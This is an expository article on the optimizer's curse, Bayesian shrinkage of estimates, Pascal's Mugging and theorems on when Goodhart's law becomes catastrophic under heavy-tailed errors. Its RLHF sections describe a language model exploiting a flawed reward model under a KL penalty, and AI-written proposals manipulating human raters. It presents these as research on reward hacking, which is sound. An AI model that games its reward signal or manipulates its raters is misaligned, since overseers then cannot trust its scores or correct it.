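Karnofsky's most striking claim is that raising an estimate can lower the value that a reasonable person should place on the option. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error in an estimate u has a standard deviation of c times u. The noise variance is then c²u², and the posterior mean is

u / (1 + c²u²)

The shrunk estimate is close to u when u is small. It peaks at 1/(2c) when u = 1/c, then falls towards zero because the noise variance grows with the square of u, faster than u itself.

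Karnofsky sets c = 1 for estimates so rough that the right answer could easily be zero or twice the estimate. An initial estimate of 1 then becomes a final estimate of 0.5, and an initial estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1. According to a follow-up GiveWell post, once the initial estimate passes 1, raising it further lowers the final estimate.

Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a small sum and threatens to harm an enormous number of people otherwise. The victim might reason that even a 0.01% chance that the threat is real justifies paying, if enough people are at stake. Multiplying by that probability, the victim still counts a claimed value of 1,000,000 as 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives about 0.000001. He concludes that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, which should carry more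 weight than a threat to harm an unimaginable number.

The result depends on how quickly the errors grow, as the table shows for three assumptions about their standard deviation.

| Estimate u | Posterior mean if the standard deviation is u | If it is half of u | If it is the square root of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
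| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

If the standard deviation grows with the square root of the estimate, the posterior mean keeps rising but levels off near 1. It eventually falls only if the standard deviation grows faster than that.

The prior already makes high values unlikely, but when all estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage toward it lowers a high estimate without ever placing it below a smaller one. A reversal in ranking comes entirely from the assumption that the error grows with the estimate, which needs its own evidence. That assumption is reasonable for a calculation that multiplies several guesses, since a huge result often means that one guess was far too high.

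An estimate made by multiplying guesses may be off by a similar factor whether the result is large or small. Its error is then about the same size on a logarithmic scale, so it makes sense to shrink the logarithm of the estimate. Suppose the prior has a median of 1, and both the prior and the error have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. An estimate of 100 then has a posterior median of 10, and an estimate of 10,000 has a posterior median of 100. The discount is severe, but a higher estimate still means a higher expected value. Karnofsky's method does extend to logarithms, as he notes, but expected value then falls as the estimate rises only if the error, measured in orders of magnitude, also grows with the estimate.

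### Replies to Karnofsky

The philosopher Toby Ord replied on GiveWell's blog on behalf of the effective-giving group Giving What We Can. He agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, and said his group already did so informally, but he thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for Pascal's Mugging. The threat is either real or empty, so its value is the claimed harm multiplied by the chance that the mugger can carry it out. That value falls as the claim grows only if the chance shrinks faster than the claim grows. A normal prior guarantees this because it makes extreme values almost impossible, but other priors do not. Karnofsky answered that the normal or log-normal form was a more reasonable approximation in such cases than Ord allowed, and that most of his own arguments did not depend on it.

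Karnofsky also doubted that Giving What We Can made the adjustment. He cited a statement by one of its members, Will Crouch, that uncertainty counts against a charity only if the donor is averse to risk or the errors tend towards overestimation. That would be true if every charity's estimate were equally uncertain, but when the estimates differ in reliability, symmetrical errors matter even to a donor who cares only about the average result, as the estimates of 3 and 1.5 show. Crouch later acknowledged that the highest estimates are probably too high.

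Another commenter, David Barry, thought the main disagreement was over how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness. He started with a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for roughly $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of such figures. He calculated that a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they span only a factor of 10. He later realized that he had not adjusted the $100 estimate for its own error, so his figures illustrate how much the assumed spread matters but don't establish what the charities achieve.

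*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) asks whether allowing for one's own mistakes protects against offers of huge rewards at tiny probabilities. In its dialogue, Pascal values his wallet and a day of happy life at one unit each. The mugger's chance of being honest is equally likely to be 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal's guess about which one applies is no better than chance. The mugger hears the guess and promises enough days of happy life to make the offer look worth 1.5 units.

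If Pascal guesses the higher chance, he should refuse, because the true chance averages about half of 10⁻¹⁶ and the offer is worth only 0.75 units. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger must promise 10,000 times as many days, and the offer is worth about 7,500 units. Pascal should therefore give his wallet to the mugger who seems less trustworthy. This follows from the same principle as the two projects with negative estimates, that a surprisingly low estimate is probably too low, though Russell's character finds it bizarre.

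Russell then lets the chance of honesty vary continuously. Pascal's prior is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his errors have a standard deviation of three. According to Russell, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. That figure seems to be a slip, because replacing the posterior variance with its reciprocal gives exactly this result. With the correct variance, the median chance is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the average is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², which is higher than Pascal's estimate, because a small possibility of much higher chances dominates the average.

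The correction supports Russell's main conclusion that a finite discount cannot protect Pascal against every offer, since the mugger can always promise more. Karnofsky reaches the opposite result because in his model the error grows with the promised payoff, so promising more makes the claim less credible. In Russell's model, the errors concern only the probability and do not depend on the payoff. The disagreement therefore depends on whether larger promises deserve a larger discount, and both models assume an answer to that question without proving it.

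### Errors that all options share

Analysts often use one assumption, such as an oil price forecast, for every option. If the forecast adds the same amount to every estimate, it cannot change their order, but it can change whether the executive should fund any of them.

Suppose three projects have estimates of 3, 2 and 1. Their true values have independent priors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each estimate has its own error with a variance of 1. The posterior means are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If the estimates also share an error with a variance of 4, the differences between them are as informative as before and still shrink by half, but their average is now only weak evidence of the projects' average value. The posterior means become 0.64, 0.14 and −0.36. The first project still has the highest posterior mean, but if the executive could earn 1 by investing the money elsewhere, she should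 now do that.

If she treated the shared error as separate noise in each estimate, the noise variance would be 5 and the posterior means would be 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The order would be right again, but the gap between the first and second projects would be a third of its correct size, so she might give up the best project for a small convenience.

A shared error can change the order if it affects only some of the options. Suppose two oil projects have estimates of 3 and 2 and depend on the same uncertain price forecast, while a solar project has an estimate of 2 and does not depend on it. With the same variances as before, the oil projects have posterior means of 0.5 and 0. The solar project has a posterior mean of 1.0 and ranks first because its estimate is more reliable. The order can also change if the price error affects a large oil field more than a small one.

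### When a less extreme option wins

If all options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, a higher estimate always gives a higher posterior mean. Among options estimated above their group's average, one with a lower estimate can have a higher posterior mean only if its estimate is more reliable, its group has a higher average, or its group varies more, and the difference must be large enough to close the gap. For an option estimated below its group's average, a more reliable estimate or a more varied group lowers the posterior mean, because either one puts more weight on the estimate. This is why the noisy estimate of −1 gave a higher posterior mean than the more reliable −0.5.

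When two estimates are both above a shared prior mean of 0, shrinkage puts the lower one ahead if the ratio of its weight to the other's is larger than the ratio of the higher estimate to the lower. The estimates of 1.5 and 3 had weights of two thirds and 0.2, a ratio of 3.3, but the estimates differed only by a factor of 2, so the lower one came out ahead. If the lower estimate is also the noisier one, the higher one stays ahead. Suspicion of high numbers in general is therefore no reason to choose the second-highest estimate.

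Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean still maximizes expected value. Ord made this point against Karnofsky's post, which he thought had confused the goal of maximizing expected value with the method of calculating it. In his view, an estimate that ignores the prior is not yet an expected value, so correcting it is consistent with that goal.

Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, thought the disagreement was more fundamental. He accepted expected value as a goal but considered explicit calculations misleading in most practical cases, because people find it too hard to put all the relevant information into numbers. He thought the Bayesian formula shows why raw estimates mislead but is much harder to use for precise calculations. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude and that intuition is often insensitive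 to such differences. The two sides disagree about how to find the posterior mean, but both could agree that a donor should choose the charity with the highest one.

A preference for safe options is separate from shrinkage. Suppose two projects both have a posterior mean of 1, but the posterior variance is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. Shrinkage has already accounted for the noise in their estimates, so an executive who cares only about the average result should be indifferent between them. She may still prefer the safer project because a large loss would bankrupt the firm, but she would have that reason even if her estimates had never suffered from the optimizer's curse.

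## Theorems on rare large errors

When options share a prior and their estimates have equally noisy, normally distributed errors, an executive should choose the option with the highest estimate. Normal errors are almost never larger than a few standard deviations, but real measurements sometimes go badly wrong, for example because someone misplaced a decimal point. The highest estimate in a large pool may then be one of those mistakes, and an option with a moderate estimate may be the better choice.

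Researchers write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value (V was the estimate in the proofs above) and X is the error. Suppose first that V and X are independent, so that good options and bad ones are equally prone to error. How much true value should the executive expect when U is very high?

### Three kinds of error

Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has the same mean and variance, but its distribution can take one of three shapes.

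If the errors are normal, the posterior mean is half the proxy, u/2. It keeps growing as the proxy grows.

The second shape is the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error x is proportional to exp(−|x|/b). Its variance is 2b², so a variance of 1 means that b is about 0.71. When u is large, almost every plausible true value v lies below it, and the probability of v is proportional to

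exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)/b)

The part containing u is the same for every v, so it cancels. This leaves a normal curve with mean 1/b and variance 1. The posterior mean therefore levels off at 1/b, or 1.41, however high the proxy goes.

The third shape is a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. Its density is 2/(π(1 + x²)²), which for large errors falls only as the inverse fourth power of their size. The posterior mean rises to about 1.5 when the proxy u is slightly above 3, then falls back towards the prior mean of 0, roughly as 4/u.

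| Proxy u | Posterior mean, normal error | Posterior mean, Laplace error | Posterior mean, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

A proxy of 3 is better than a proxy of 20 only with Student-t errors. With Laplace errors, a higher proxy is never worse, but increases above about 4 make little difference.

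The error distributions differ in how much rarer an error becomes when it grows by one more unit. With normal errors, each extra unit makes the error rarer by a larger factor than the last, so the most likely way to reach a proxy of 20 is a value of 10 plus an error of 10. With Laplace errors, the factor is the same for every unit, so once the true value reaches 1/b, any further increase in the proxy is more likely to come from the error. With Student-t errors, the factor shrinks with each unit, so an error that is already large is almost as likely to be one unit larger.

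Extreme proxy values are also much more common with Student-t errors. About one option in 4,500 would have a proxy above 10, compared with fewer than one in a trillion with normal errors.

### Errors between and beyond the three

Generalized normal distributions cover the cases between these. Their density is proportional to exp(−|x/s|^β), where s sets the width and β sets the shape. A β of 2 gives the normal distribution, a β of 1 gives the Laplace, and smaller values give heavier tails. Numerical integration shows that, when true values and errors have equal variance, the posterior mean stays bounded as the proxy grows only if the error's β is at most 1 and smaller than the true value's β. With normal true values and an error β of 1.5, for example, the posterior mean grows without limit, though only about as fast as the square root of the proxy.

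Errors can also be heavy-tailed overall when each one is normal. Suppose each option's error has its own standard deviation, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 3.3, and the executive does not know each option's standard deviation. If she did, she could shrink each estimate by its own weight. Most errors are modest, but a huge estimate almost always comes from an option with a huge standard deviation. If true values are standard normal, the posterior mean peaks at about 0.6 when the estimate is near 2, then falls to 0.24 at an estimate of 10 and to about 0.1 at 100.

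As the score rises, the posterior mean can fall and then recover. Suppose 99% of errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, while 1% come from a fault that adds about 10, with the same spread. A score of 4 then has a posterior mean of 2. Scores of 8 and 10 almost certainly reflect the fault, so their posterior means are −1 and 0. At a score of 14, the posterior mean is 2 again. These errors have light tails, so light tails alone do not guarantee that a higher score always means a higher posterior mean.

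### Why one large term dominates

Thomas and Kwa worked out general conditions in a 2023 post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and a technical appendix. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates the results as Theorems 5 and 6. Both theorems model optimization as keeping only options whose proxy exceeds a threshold t and raising t without limit.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Theorem 5 uses a slightly stronger property, that the errors are subexponential. This means that, for large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that one error exceeds x. So when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. Student-t and lognormal errors have this property, but Laplace errors do not.

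Theorem 5 concerns true values and errors that are independent. It requires that the true value has a finite average, that the error is subexponential, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. More exactly, for some power p greater than 1,

t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows

Under these conditions, the average true value of the options above the threshold returns to the average of all options:

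average of V, given V + X ≥ t → average of V

Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart, because the selection ends up achieving nothing.

The proof divides the possible true values into four ranges, using a boundary h that grows with t, but much more slowly.

| Range of the true value | Why it adds little to the average |
|---|---|
| Below −h | Such low values are rare, and they would need an even larger error to pass. |
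| Between −h and h | The error's tail is so flat here that these values pass almost equally often, so their distribution barely changes. |
| Between h and t − h | Both the value and the error would have to be fairly large, which is much rarer than one very large error. |
| Above t − h | The value's tail is so much lighter that a value this large is far rarer than an error this large. |

As t rises, almost all the surviving options come from the second range. With the Student-t errors above and a threshold of 20, an error of 10 is about 16 times as likely as an error of 20, which favors options with a true value of 10. But a true value of 10 is e⁵⁰ times less likely than a true value of 0. With normal errors the comparison reverses, because a true value of 10 plus an error of 10 is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a true value of 0 plus an error of 20.

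Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. The value and the error are again independent, and the error's tail must fall faster than any exponential:

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows

For some error distributions, including normal and bounded ones, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as selection becomes stricter. This holds if the true value has a finite average and no upper limit, no matter how heavy its tail is.

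To prove this, we compare options worth less than c with options worth more than c + 1, for any level c. An option from the better group can pass the threshold t with an error at least one unit smaller. As t rises, the probability of the smaller error divided by that of the larger one grows without limit, so among the options that pass, the better group eventually outnumbers the other by any factor. Since this holds for every c, the average value of the options that pass eventually exceeds any level.

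Laplace errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. An error one unit smaller is always e^(1/b) times as likely, which is why the posterior mean in the example levelled off instead of growing or falling back.

If both the value and the error are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the value's tail is heavier by the margin in Theorem 5, a very high proxy is almost entirely true value. If the two have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the posterior mean is u/2, as with normal errors of variance 1, but this mean is misleading because the option is probably worth either almost the whole proxy or almost nothing, with equal chances. A second measurement before committing would therefore be very informative.

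If error is independent of true value, the options that pass a threshold also cannot be worse on average than options picked at random, because an option with a higher true value is always at least as likely to pass. The same holds for choosing the option with the highest proxy value in a pool of any size. Catastrophic Goodhart in this sense wastes the resources spent on selection and produces a false forecast, but does no other harm.

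The theorems describe what happens in the limit, but an executive has a finite number of options. Kwa and colleagues simulated choosing the best of N options, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. True values had a standard deviation of 2 and most errors had a standard deviation of 1, so the proxy was a good guide to ordinary options. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising with N. In five of six combinations with Student-t or lognormal errors, it peaked when N was around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it kept rising until N was near the top of the range. Errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an even heavier tail, made the proxy useless from the start.

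### Weak and strong versions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently derived similar results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They studied the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top-scoring fraction of options, as well as the goal's average.

They first took a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with exponentially distributed errors. Among cases where the proxy exceeds a certain threshold, the correlation between proxy and goal is exactly zero, and raising the threshold further doesn't change the average goal. If the errors' standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, that average is about 0.999, so selecting for a higher proxy stops helping only when the goal is already close to its maximum. They call this a weak Goodhart effect. When both the goal and the errors are normally distributed, the correlation also goes to zero as the threshold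 rises, but extremely slowly.

When errors follow a power law, the average goal of the chosen options rises as the selection threshold increases, then drops sharply back to the level of a random choice. During the drop, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top options, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart effect. An option with a low goal needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot it by an amount proportional to their size, so the worst options that pass tend to have the highest scores. This negative correlation does not mean the chosen options are worse than average.

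El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be. A proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal would justify narrowing the options to the top 14% but no further, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the goal is bounded. In their example with a power-law goal and errors with a heavier power-law tail, selection became harmful only when they kept about one option in four million.

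They could not prove a result for lognormal errors and a bounded goal. Their numerical calculations suggested that the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level than before, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the average must eventually return to that of a random choice, because lognormal errors are subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail, so Theorem 5 applies.

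### Limiting how far optimization goes

People who optimize against a flawed proxy often try to limit the damage by staying close to a starting point they trust. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to produce outputs that it scores highly. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a multiple β of the KL divergence (this β is unrelated to the shape parameter above), which for new probabilities P and old probabilities Q is

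KL(P‖Q) = sum over outputs of P × log(P / Q)

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average, there is another distribution with an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as one likes.

The construction raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c, and slightly lowers the probability of everything else. Those scores are all above t, so as t grows the average rises by at least c. The KL divergence is at most about

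(c / t) × log(1 / P(U > t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero.

If the original model's scores follow the Student-t distribution above, about one output in 4.7 billion scores over 1,000, and such outputs average 1,500. A new model that produces them one time in 1,000 has an average score 1.5 higher, at a KL divergence of only 0.014 from the original. If the new model instead produces outputs scoring above a million one time in a million, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is about 0.00003. If the original model's scores were standard normal, the same rise would need a divergence of at least 1.125.

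Theorem 2 shows the opposite for light tails. A bound on the KL divergence also bounds the change in the average, which goes to zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which build a text one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. Such a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its token choices hardly differ from the original model's.

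Together, the theorems show that when the true value is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the average proxy can go to infinity while the KL divergence goes to zero. By Theorem 2, the average true value then ends up no higher than the original model's. Even a strong KL penalty does not rule out such a model, because its KL divergence is close to zero.

Training will not necessarily find these models. Kwa and colleagues accept that the KL divergence might grow along with the score, which could let the true value grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how badly it does so. Once the average score is very high, giving up some quality to make the exploits more extreme works better than making them rarer. This argument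 relies on a toy model and does not prove anything about actual training.

Under Theorem 4, the positive counterpart, if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty β shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the theorem requires the error and the true value to be independent, but the formal statement omits this condition. The short proof does not use independence either, and its last step assumes the growth it is meant to prove.

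The best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(U/β), up to a constant. Because U = V + X, this factor is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If the true value V and the error X are independent, the optimization therefore changes the distribution of V as if there were no error. If V is standard normal, its average under the best policy is 1/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks.

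Laplace errors are a problem here, even though the paper's definition counts them as light-tailed. The split works only while β is larger than b. As β falls towards b, the average error goes to infinity, while the average true value rises only to 1/b, the same limit as in the three-error example. When β is below b, there is no best policy because the objective has no upper limit. The theorem therefore needs errors whose tails fall faster than an exponential, as in Theorem 6.

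A different measure of distance can close the gap that Theorem 1 exploits. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, so it reacts strongly when something very rare becomes merely unusual. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes the bound

|new average| ≤ √(1 + chi-squared divergence) × √(old average of the squared score)

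If the original scores have mean 0 and variance 1, limiting the chi-squared divergence to 3 keeps the new average at or below 2, whatever the shape of the tail. The change that raised the average by 1.5 had a KL divergence of 0.014 but a chi-squared divergence of about 4,700.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a similar bound for the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that raise the ratio of new to old probabilities to a chosen power. The bound covers sub-Weibull scores, whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ above zero. These include many heavy-tailed distributions but no power laws, so the bound does not cover the Student-t example, which the chi-squared bound covers. They also show that the average score of the best of n outputs grows no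 faster than a power of log n.

These bounds limit the proxy, but a bounded proxy can still be a poor guide to the true value. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), KL limits, even when they work, cap the damage a flawed reward can do without correcting the reward, and some recent large-scale training runs have dropped the KL penalty altogether. Clipping extreme scores also removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it creates a new error when the true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with a trading program whose rare huge losses matter most.

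### When the error depends on the value

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 require independence, which Kwa and colleagues say probably fails in practice. They had hoped to replace it with a weaker condition. An obvious candidate is that, for every true value, the proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, but they give a counterexample in a footnote.

In one counterexample, true values are standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so exceptional options are measured perfectly. This proxy is at least as accurate as one with an error variance of 4 everywhere. Yet its posterior mean stays bounded as the estimate u increases, whereas with a variance of 4 everywhere the posterior mean would be u/5 and grow without limit.

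A true value of 20 with no error has a probability proportional to e⁻²⁰⁰, while a true value of 1 with an error of 19 has a probability proportional to about e⁻⁴⁶. So a proxy of 20 nearly always comes from an ordinary option with a large error. When every option had a noisy estimate, moderately good options with moderately large errors could also reach 20, but they cannot now that their estimates are exact.

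Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value goes to 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation suggests that the limit is 1. Among options between −1 and 1, the probability of a true value v, given a proxy u, is proportional to

exp(uv/4 − 5v²/8)

As u grows, the first term gives more weight to the highest available v, which is 1. The posterior mean is 0.56 at a proxy of 10, 0.77 at 20 and 0.96 at 100. The condition being tested still fails with the corrected limit, because a true value with no upper bound still averages no more than 1 under extreme selection. A proxy of 2 also gives a higher posterior mean, about 0.88, than a proxy of 10, even though all the errors are light-tailed.

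Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, appear to reach a more reassuring conclusion. They find that dependence does not change the outcome when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. But they prove this only for a goal and error that are jointly normal, with the goal varying more than the error. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal above a high threshold m is about

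m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

In the counterexample, the error's variance changes abruptly with the true value, so the pair is not jointly normal and the two results are compatible.

Their condition on the variances matters too. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so harder selection makes the goal worse without limit. The proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, which someone could notice in ordinary data. The example also shows that Theorem 4 is false as worded, since both terms are light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit.

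When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the goal, selection can do harm, rather than merely waste effort as in Theorem 5. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a goal that is never negative and averages 1, with power-law errors that tend to be largest when the goal is smallest. Selecting for higher and higher proxy values drives the average goal toward its minimum of 0. In one version, with a smallest possible error of 1 and a power-law exponent of 3, the goal averages about 0.14 among options whose proxy exceeds 10 and about 0.003 among those whose proxy exceeds 20. The goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter power-law tail, because large errors are then more tightly linked to small goals.

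El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further and let the average goal fall to minus infinity. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance for every value of the goal. Only the thickness of its tail varies, and it is thickest for the worst options. Checking the proxy's bias and variance at every value of the goal would therefore not reveal the problem.

Some dependence seems likely in the application Thomas and Kwa had in mind, choosing AI-written research proposals by human experts' ratings. They expected ambitious proposals to vary more in true value and also to be harder to judge. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made the more basic objection that an expert's rating may be sound for ordinary proposals, but a proposal written to manipulate the reader would break the link between rating and quality, and the resulting error would not resemble independent random noise.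 The objection also applies to Theorem 6, the reassuring result, which relies on independence as much as Theorem 5 does.

### What to do with an extreme score

The three-error example shows what an executive gains from knowing the shape of the errors. Suppose she can fund one of two projects, with proxies of 3 and 10. A colleague with the same choice assumes that all errors are normal with variance 1, so he always picks the project with the proxy of 10 and forecasts a value of 5.

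| Actual errors | Her choice | Expected true value of her choice | Expected true value of his choice | Shortfall from his forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Laplace | 10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.59 |
| Student-t | 3 | 1.51 | 0.42 | 4.58 |

With Laplace errors, his mistake makes his forecast wrong, but he still picks the right project. She would also fund the project with a proxy of 10, but would switch to the other if it were cheaper by more than about 0.07. With Student-t errors, he also picks the wrong project. If there were many projects, she would look for proxies slightly above 3 and treat anything much higher as a probable mistake.

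His assumption has no built-in safeguard. *Robust Gaussian Filtering using a Pseudo Measurement* (2015), a paper on combining sensor readings, makes the same point about engineering. With normal errors, the posterior mean shifts in proportion to the reading, so a single faulty reading can move it any distance. An engineer who believed the normal model should accept odds of about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 that no reading will ever be more than eight standard deviations off, but few would.

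The opposite mistake does less harm. If she assumes Student-t errors when they are normal, she will prefer a proxy of 3 to a proxy of 6 and get an average true value of 1.5 instead of 3. But with normal errors, only about one option in 90,000 has a proxy above 6, so she will rarely face that choice.

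## Wrong priors and errors the model leaves out

An executive can choose badly if she is wrong about the size of the errors, even when she is right about their shape. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and she believes that every estimate has a normal error with variance 1, so she halves each estimate. Option A has an estimate of 6 and option B an estimate of 4, so she computes posterior means of 3 and 2 and takes A.

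But A's estimate came from a rushed study, and its noise variance is really 9. The correct weight on it is 1/(1 + 9), so A's posterior mean is 0.6. She was right about B, which is worth 2 on average. Choosing A gives her 1.4 less on average than choosing B, and 2.4 less than she forecast for A. The zero-surprise proof does not apply here, because it assumes that her error model is correct.

### Why a wider search makes it worse

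Suppose 1% of options have a noise variance of 9 and the rest have a noise variance of 1, but she still believes every option has a noise variance of 1. The estimates have a standard deviation of 3.2 for the noisy options and 1.4 for the others, so noisy options are rare among moderate estimates but common among extreme ones.

| Estimate | Share of such options that are noisy | Her forecast | Average true value |
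|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.0 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 40% | 2.5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 86% | 3.0 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 4.0 | 0.80 |

Only about one option in 3,300 has an estimate above 6. If she considers ten options, she will almost never see one, and the option she picks is worth about 1.1 on average. If she considers 10,000, she will see about three. The highest estimate then averages nearly 8, and she forecasts a value of 4, but the option is worth only about 0.8, less than she gets from considering ten. Someone who knew which estimates were noisy could get 2.7 on average from the same 10,000 options.

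Moving to the second-highest estimate would not help her, because in a pool of 10,000 that option is usually noisy too, and it is worth about as little.

A wrong prior does less damage if all options share it and their estimates are equally noisy. Suppose the true values of three options have a variance of 0.25, but a decision maker believes it is 1, and the noise variance is 1. She still ranks the options as she would with the correct prior. Her forecast for the winner averages 0.47, but its true value averages 0.19. She therefore overestimates its value by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.76 if she had used the raw estimates, so shrinking with the wrong prior still removes more than half of the bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually overestimate the variance, because those who are unsure tend to state a prior that is flatter than the real distribution.

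If she makes the opposite mistake and believes the variance is 0.25 when it is 1, she forecasts 0.24 for a winner that is worth 0.60. The projects she funds will do better on average than she forecast, but she will turn down a project that costs 0.4 and would have paid for itself.

### Does Bayes remove the curse?

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser's 2011 essay, calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" but adds that analysts need to understand how uncertain both the estimates and the true values are. Some readers thought that meeting this condition was the whole difficulty. One pointed out that the corrected numbers still depend on prior guesses about the noise, so at worst the correction hides old mistakes.

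In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar claim about the goals people give AI systems. He proposed giving a system both a best guess at what people want and an estimate of how wrong such guesses tend to be. In his example, a robot crosses a room full of objects, some of which people would hate to see crushed. People first tell it they care about one object in twelve. After some breakages they say one in nine, and later one in six. The robot infers that they keep underestimating, so it assumes one in three and takes a more careful route. If designers accounted for all their uncertainty in this way, Armstrong wrote, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

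Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He thought an analyst's forecasts should be calibrated as well as right by the standards of her own prior. Forecasts are calibrated if nobody could improve them by systematically moving them up or down, so projects that a calibrated analyst forecasts at 3 are worth 3 on average.

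The executive with the 10,000 options is not calibrated, because the options she forecasts at 3 are worth 0.94 on average. A colleague who kept records could correct her forecasts without knowing anything about rushed studies. She cannot correct them within her own model, because it gives no probability to any noise variance other than 1. She will therefore attribute every disappointment to bad luck, no matter how many there are.

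Her model lacks realizability, the condition that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. If she had also considered the hypothesis that 1% of studies are much noisier than the rest, enough disappointments would have led her to it. Without realizability, Bayesian learning may never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After a hundred tosses, a difference of ten between heads and tails is typical, and it gives him odds of 59,049 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis. If he keeps tossing, he will eventually become just as sure of the other one.

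A learner becomes calibrated by seeing how her forecasts turn out, so she may still be wrong about values she has rarely seen. An executive might correct her forecasts using years of searches through ten options, which give her almost no records of estimates above 6. If she then searches 10,000 options, her corrections do not cover the one she picks. For this reason, Demski thinks calibrated learning largely deals with regressional Goodhart but leaves extreme cases unresolved.

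### A mixture of proxies

Demski also questioned whether uncertainty about the goal makes optimization safe. If several proxies are each roughly right but become unsafe under heavy optimization, their weighted average is another roughly right proxy. It may withstand more optimization than any of them, but he saw no reason for it to withstand an unlimited amount.

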